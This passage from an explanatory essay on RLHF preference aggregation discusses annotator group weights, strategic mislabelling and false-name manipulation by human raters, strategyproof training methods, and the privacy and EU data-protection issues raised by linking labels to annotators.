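Ali and colleagues take the third row as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. Part of the gain could come from having more data, because majority voting reduces about three ratings per response to one. But averaging also leaves one rating per response, and it worked nearly as well as keeping all the ratings. Averaging may have helped because it preserves mild views, whereas a majority vote turns two 4s and a 1 into a 4. Training only on responses that all annotators rated the same worked worst, but it also discarded about 85% of the responses.

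The experiment shows that a model trained on different people's ratings behaves differently. It doesn't show that a model trained on a group's ratings suits that group better, because no members of the groups judged the trained models. Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so training on their ratings would have done less to change the model's manner. That model may have scored lower only because GPT-4o-mini, the judge, rates responses more like White participants do. Two human experts agreed with the judge on 85% of 50 responses, but two people can't represent all the groups.

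The effects recurred across the seven models, so they are unlikely to depend on one model's quirks. But all seven were trained on feedback from the same participants, so if the 138 Black participants happened to be unusual, all seven models would be affected. A proper replication would recruit new raters, include topics other than gender, and ask people from each group to compare the finished models without knowing which was which.

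### Consequences for weights, personal models and pooling

Group weights can be useful even when membership predicts little about any one person's preferences. Suppose 80% of the annotators come from group A in the earlier example, but only half the users do. The annotators choose the cautious answer 57% of the time, which falls to 52.5% after reweighting to match the users. With $k$ at 10, the trained model would give the cautious answer 94% of the time without reweighting and 73% with it.

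But extra weight for a group applies to all its members, so doubling A's weight also doubles the weight of the 40% of A's choices that favour the blunt answer. The case for a group weight is therefore strongest on questions where the group differs from others, such as jokes about immigrants' accents. A developer can find these questions by having people from each group judge the same answers, but small samples are too imprecise. With 100 people from each group, the margin of error on a 15-point gap is about 14 points.

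For personal models, the evidence favours collecting a few labels from each person over asking about their demographics. Once a developer can link labels to the person who gave them, age and race seem to add almost nothing. The results are less encouraging for the proposal by Conitzer and colleagues to predict ratings for a representative sample of feature profiles. If the features are demographic and don't help the model predict new people's ratings, it will give nearly the same ratings to every profile. The sample would match the population's demographics, but its ratings would be close to the average of the people who did the labelling. Recruiting some people from each missing group and collecting their labels is slower but much safer.

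Pooled training is still a poor fit for people whose preferences differ. Most of the variation it ignores lies within groups, so a developer that checks only for gaps between groups will miss most of it. In the example, a model that gave each answer half the time would close the gap between A and B, but people in both groups would get the answer they didn't want half the time. For choices that affect only the person asking, following one earlier label from each user would give 82% of people in either group the answer they wanted.

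## Manipulation and privacy when identity is recorded

The arguments for and against using identity mostly assume that annotators label honestly. But an annotator who wants the model to behave in a certain way may be more likely to get that result by mislabelling, and An and Du expect annotators to act strategically once they understand how the developer combines their labels. Recording identity prevents some kinds of strategic mislabelling but makes others worthwhile. It also gives the developer a record of each annotator's opinions.

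In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate an answer from 0 to 10. Their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6, which average 5. If the first person enters 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to their honest rating of 3. The median is 6 either way. Someone whose honest rating is below the median can change the median only by entering a rating above it, which moves the median further from their honest rating. Lying therefore never helps when the median is used, provided that people care only about how close the final score is to their honest rating.

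Annotators can also gain by ranking a rival to their favorite answer lower than they honestly would. In the earlier example with 23 voters, C won the Borda count with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Nine voters ranked the options BCA. If two of them had claimed to prefer A to C, C would have dropped to 23 points and B would have won. Pooled training often amounts to a Borda count, so annotators could try the same thing by picking A over C whenever the two appear together. Conitzer and colleagues point out the classic result that, with three or more options, every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonesty. Keeping the rule secret makes lying harder, but they doubt that a developer can rely on secrecy.

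### Exaggerating with two-way choices

Annotators choosing between two answers can exaggerate a preference by picking their favorite more consistently than they honestly would, even though they have no rating scale to inflate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who values the first answer 1 more than the second picks it 73% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this person would gain under pooled training by picking it more often. If the annotator gives a share $\lambda$ of the labels on every query, honest labels on this query improve their welfare by $0.23\lambda$ compared with a coin flip, while always picking the first answer improves it by $0.5\lambda$. Someone who values the first answer 5 more already picks it 99.3% of the time and could gain little more than 1% by exaggerating.

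They also prove that annotators never gain by misreporting when labels are free of noise, meaning that people always pick the answer they value more. Each label then acts as a vote on one query, and a false vote can only move the model away from what the annotator prefers. Both results need the same assumptions as the random-annotator result, including matching queries in training and use, so they don't cover a model that always gives the higher-scoring answer.

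When labels are noisy, annotators can gain by lying, but only mildly. An annotator who exaggerates as far as possible picks their favourite answer every time, which is what most instructions ask for anyway. If everyone did so, the labels would be noise-free and nobody could gain by exaggerating further. The developer would no longer be able to infer how strongly people prefer an answer from how consistently they choose it. This loss matters little to a developer who only wants to count votes, but it would badly mislead one who uses linked labels to estimate average reward.

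### Averaging personal models, or taking their median

Fitting a separate reward function to each annotator and averaging them gives a dishonest annotator more scope to manipulate the result. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method strategyproof if no annotator can ever gain by misreporting, and show that several existing methods, including MaxMin training, are not. In an example adapted from theirs, answer A scores 0.5 for detail and 0.5 for warmth, while answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. Ana gives detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 0, Ben does the reverse, and Carla gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Ana prefers B, so she labels as if she disliked warmth, with a weight of −1.

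| How the developer combines weights | Ana is honest | Ana pretends to hate warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Average | A wins, 0.50 to 0.40 | B wins, 0.40 to 0.33 |
| Median of each weight | A wins, 0.50 to 0.45 | A wins, 0.50 to 0.45 |

Ana's lie lowers the average weight on warmth from 0.47 to 0.13. The median stays at Carla's 0.4 because Ana's true weight was already below it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues build a training method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, on this property. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes someone's labels most probable.) It has four steps:

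1. Fit a list of weights to each annotator's labels.
2. Work out a range of weights that those labels could plausibly support.
3. Take the median across annotators, one feature at a time, for every combination of weights within the ranges.
4. Score each possible policy by its worst result under any of those medians, and choose the policy with the best score.

The first step requires linked labels, though an arbitrary code for each annotator is enough.

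Let $d$ be the number of features, $k$ the number of annotators and $n$ the number of labels from each. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most that annotator $i$ can expect to gain by lying is

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $\kappa_i$ is large if the questions put to annotator $i$ reveal little about some of the ways the model could end up behaving. The method is therefore only approximately strategyproof, but four times as many labels from each person halve the limit. If annotators are honest, the model's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

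$$\sqrt{d/k} + \kappa^{*} k\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $\kappa^{*}$ measures how poorly the labels cover the best policy. Halving both terms would take four times as many annotators and 64 times as many labels from each. These are upper limits, so the real cost may be lower, but Kleine Buening and colleagues don't test the method on a language model.

The guarantee assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the model can adjust each feature independently. If adding detail always makes a response less warm, someone who likes both may gain by hiding a liking for warmth. The first term also shrinks only if the median gets close to the average as more annotators join. It wouldn't in the Pell Grant example, where most people mildly dislike the information and a few need it badly. The median would be mild dislike however great the need, so the property that blocks Ana's lie also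 keeps the strength of those few people's real preferences from affecting the result.

### What full protection would cost

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without such assumptions, a fully strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward, where $k$ is the number of annotators. With ten annotators, it could lose nine-tenths of that reward. Their proof translates training into an election with three or more options. A strategyproof rule for such an election either always follows one fixed voter, who may disagree with everyone else, or chooses only between two fixed options, which may both be bad.

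*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) proves a related result about rules that merge everyone's rankings into one. No such rule can be anonymous, strategyproof and unanimous if there are either at least five options and an even number of voters, or four options and a number of voters divisible by four. A rule is unanimous if it ranks X above Y whenever every voter does. Lederer found the proof with a computer search and checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle.

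The theorem assumes that voters want the final ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs as possible. Under the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest total disagreements with the submitted rankings, a voter can get a better result by misreporting. In Lederer's example with five voters, one voter's true ranking is BCDA, and honest voting produces DABC, which disagrees with it on four pairs. If this voter submits CBDA instead, the result is CDAB, which disagrees with the true ranking on only three.

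Dropping anonymity would remove the obstacle. A rule that always follows one voter is strategyproof and unanimous, and Lederer cites less extreme rules that also treat voters unequally. This is a weak argument for using annotators' identities, because it supports unequal treatment of any kind, whoever benefits. The theorem also doesn't cover every case. Suitable anonymous rules exist for four options and three or five voters, and the Kemeny rule can't be manipulated when there are three or fewer options. Most annotators compare two answers at a time rather than rank a shared list, so the result bears most directly on a version of RLHF that Conitzer and colleagues propose, in which a jury ranks several answers and the developer trains on the combined ranking.

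### One person with several accounts

A rule is false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by taking part under more than one name. The median resists lies, but it is not false-name-proof. If one person honestly rates an answer 3 and two others rate it 6, the median is 6. The first person can open two more accounts and enter the same honest rating from each, which makes the ratings 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6 and lowers the median to 3. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method has the same weakness, because each account adds another list of weights to the median.

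A system that can't tell people apart receives the same data from three people who agree as from one person with three accounts, so it must treat both cases the same way. If three real supporters of an answer would outvote two opponents, one supporter with three accounts would too. A voting rule can prevent this only by making extra support nearly worthless. Conitzer and Yokoo explain in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (2010) that with two options, the best false-name-proof rule follows the votes if they are unanimous and otherwise flips a coin. A vote of 100 to 1 would therefore end in a coin flip. Conitzer proves in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* that with more options, a false-name-proof rule that is neutral and never rewards abstaining can do no better than draw two options at random and apply the same test to them.

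Weighting some accounts more than others wouldn't ensure that nobody gains by adding votes or by abstaining. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that any rule with this property must be anonymous, meaning the result can't depend on who cast which vote. If the rule also picks its winner without using chance, it can't be neutral, meaning it can't treat all options alike.

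One advantage of pooled training is that annotators can't gain influence by spreading the same labels over several accounts. Giving each annotator equal weight creates an incentive to do this. In the earlier example of three annotators with 80, 10 and 10 labels, equal weights cut the first annotator's influence to a third. If the first annotator had spread the 80 labels evenly over eight accounts, the developer would see ten annotators with ten labels each, and the first annotator's influence would return to 80%.

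Making extra accounts costly is a partial solution. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose that getting your way is worth 1 and each additional vote costs $c$. If options A and B each have at least one vote and A has more, their best rule picks A with probability

$$\min\{1,\ \tfrac12 + c\,(x_A - x_B)\},$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the numbers of votes. With $c = 0.15$ and a vote of 5 to 3, A wins 80% of the time. One more vote raises a side's chances by at most 0.15, which is exactly what it costs. In large groups the margin is usually big enough for the majority's choice to win with near certainty. But if people can share the cost of extra votes, the best rule performs much worse. With $c = 0.1$ and between a third and two-thirds of people favouring A, it picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in large groups. Paid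 annotation also reverses the assumption about cost, because a second account can earn a second wage.

The remaining option is to check who people are. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, stop a program from opening thousands of accounts but don't stop someone from opening five by hand. Conitzer and Yokoo expect that demanding a social security number would drive most users away. Conitzer's *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* proposes checking only certain groups of submissions, chosen based on their content, and discarding some if they turn out to come from the same person. A simpler method for a developer that works through contractors is to have the contractor check each person's identity once and give the developer only a code.

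### Claiming a group, a credential or a good record

Giving a group extra weight gives people a reason to claim membership falsely. Suppose a developer reweights a pool of 80 people from group A and 20 from group B to match a population that is half A and half B. A member of A who claims to belong to B nearly quadruples their influence. If 20 members of A do this, the recorded pool becomes 60 A and 40 B. Group B still gets half the total weight, but its real members hold only 25%, compared with 20% before reweighting.

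People may lie on such a form for money as well as for political reasons if a project pays more for scarce groups. Honest mistakes also occur, as they did in Munir and colleagues' recruitment. A developer can check a pharmacist's licence against a public register, but it has no good way to check someone's religion or sexual orientation. Group weights are therefore easiest to defend when the developer recruits through organisations that already know their members, and hardest to defend when anyone can claim membership by ticking a box.

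MaxMin training infers groups from annotators' choices, so annotators don't have to report their identity on a form. But they can then enter a protected group by labelling as its members do, and can make themselves seem worse off than they are. Welfare floors create a similar incentive, because people who appear to fall below the minimum get extra weight.

Reliability scores encourage a different kind of dishonesty. When a developer estimates accuracy from agreement, annotators can raise their scores by guessing or copying the others' answers. Suppose someone with an unusual sense of humour cares only about jokes, which make up 10% of the questions. If they labelled only the jokes, and did so honestly, they would appear 10% accurate and get a weight of −2.20. If they also labelled the other questions by giving the answers they expected from most annotators, they could match the estimated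 answers on 95% of those questions and 86.5% overall. Their answers about jokes would then get a weight of 1.86. Scoring each topic separately would prevent this but require many more labels.

Payments can also encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer-prediction schemes, which work without an answer key by paying people according to how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest pays two annotators when they agree, which can reward both for guessing the popular answer. Bayesian truth serum also asks people to predict how others will answer, and pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. That gives someone with an unusual opinion a reason to report it. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

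These results show what an annotator could gain from manipulation, but they don't measure how often annotators attempt it. A contractor who labels code for an hourly wage has little reason to steer the model. Activists whose ratings in a public chatbot are used for training have much more reason to, and they can open accounts for free.

### What a linked record reveals

The codes that let a developer limit each person's influence also link that person's answers into a profile. Fifteen two-way choices can be answered in 32,768 ways. If the 3,603 people in the Community Alignment dataset all answered the same fifteen questions at random, the chance that anyone else shared a given person's answers would be about one in ten. Real opinions cluster, so it would take more than fifteen answers to single someone out, but the typical annotator in that dataset made 67 comparisons. A colleague who remembers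 some of an annotator's answers might be able to find the rest.

In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a few film ratings with approximate dates were usually enough to pick out one subscriber's record in a dataset that Netflix had released without names. Annotators' records could reveal more than film ratings do, since many questions concern religion, politics or sex. A personal reward model has the same problem, because a short list of someone's moral weights also describes that person.

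Background questions add to the risk because a full set of answers is often unique, so it can identify a person almost as well as a name. Fleisig and colleagues warn that members of a seriously persecuted group may not be safe identifying themselves at all. The people whom group weights are meant to protect may therefore have the most reason not to answer.

### Data protection law in the European Union

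Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing personal data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, as well as data on health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The ban does not cover age, sex or education. Developers would most likely rely on the exception for explicit consent, but annotators can withdraw consent at any time, and European regulators doubt that workers can give it freely to an employer.

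Article 9 of the GDPR may still apply to a developer that removes the demographic form. Forty linked labels about abortion and immigration can reveal an annotator's politics, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which reveal a sensitive trait indirectly also count. If names are replaced with codes, the data remain personal for anyone who can reasonably trace a code back to the annotator. In 2025 the court accepted that the same coded data may be personal for the organisation that holds the key linking codes to names, but not for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. Developers therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to let a contractor keep the key.

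The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds a narrow exception for finding and correcting bias. Article 10(5) of the original text lets providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary for that purpose. Providers must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, restrict access to the sensitive data, avoid sharing it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. General chatbots usually fall outside the high-risk category, and giving more weight to a religious minority's feedback on jokes may not count as correcting bias under the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and models, so developers should check the wording in force before relying on it.

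### Less intrusive identifiers

Random codes support most of the well-supported uses of identity: equal influence for each annotator, reliability scores, repeat labels and personal models. A developer can limit what a code reveals by issuing new codes for each project, so that nobody can link an annotator's records across projects. It could even change each annotator's code every ten labels, which is about as many as some personal models need. But then someone who gives eighty labels would look like eight people, and the developer could no longer equalise influence unless the contractor also limited how many codes each person gets.

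Survey answers can sometimes replace demographics. Fleisig and colleagues found that three facts about annotators (their race, whether they thought toxic comments were a problem, and which kinds of social media they used) predicted ratings of offensiveness as accurately as the full set of demographic questions (both had an average error of 0.79). The best set of three still included race. Answers about media habits can hint at someone's age without establishing it, which protects privacy but makes them a poor basis for guaranteeing a group's weight. Survey answers are most useful when a developer has no codes linking labels to annotators, because they add little once it has a few linked labels from each annotator.

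Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about an individual from the finished result. A training method $M$ satisfies it at level $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S].$$

Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. Developers achieve this by adding random noise, which shifts a count of votes by ten on average under the standard method. That is a tenth of a percentage point in a pool of 10,000 people but ten points in a group of 100, so results for small minorities lose the most accuracy. Protecting whole people instead of single labels also requires the developer to know which labels came from the same person, so as to limit how much each person contributes.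 Fleisig and colleagues mention differential privacy as a possible safeguard for annotators but don't test it.

The same inequality limits manipulation, because one person's data can hardly change the result even if that person lies. It limits the influence of honest labels to the same degree. The protection weakens when people have several accounts. Someone with eight accounts could raise the probability of a result by a factor of $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2, so a developer that relies on differential privacy still needs someone to check that each annotator signs up only once.
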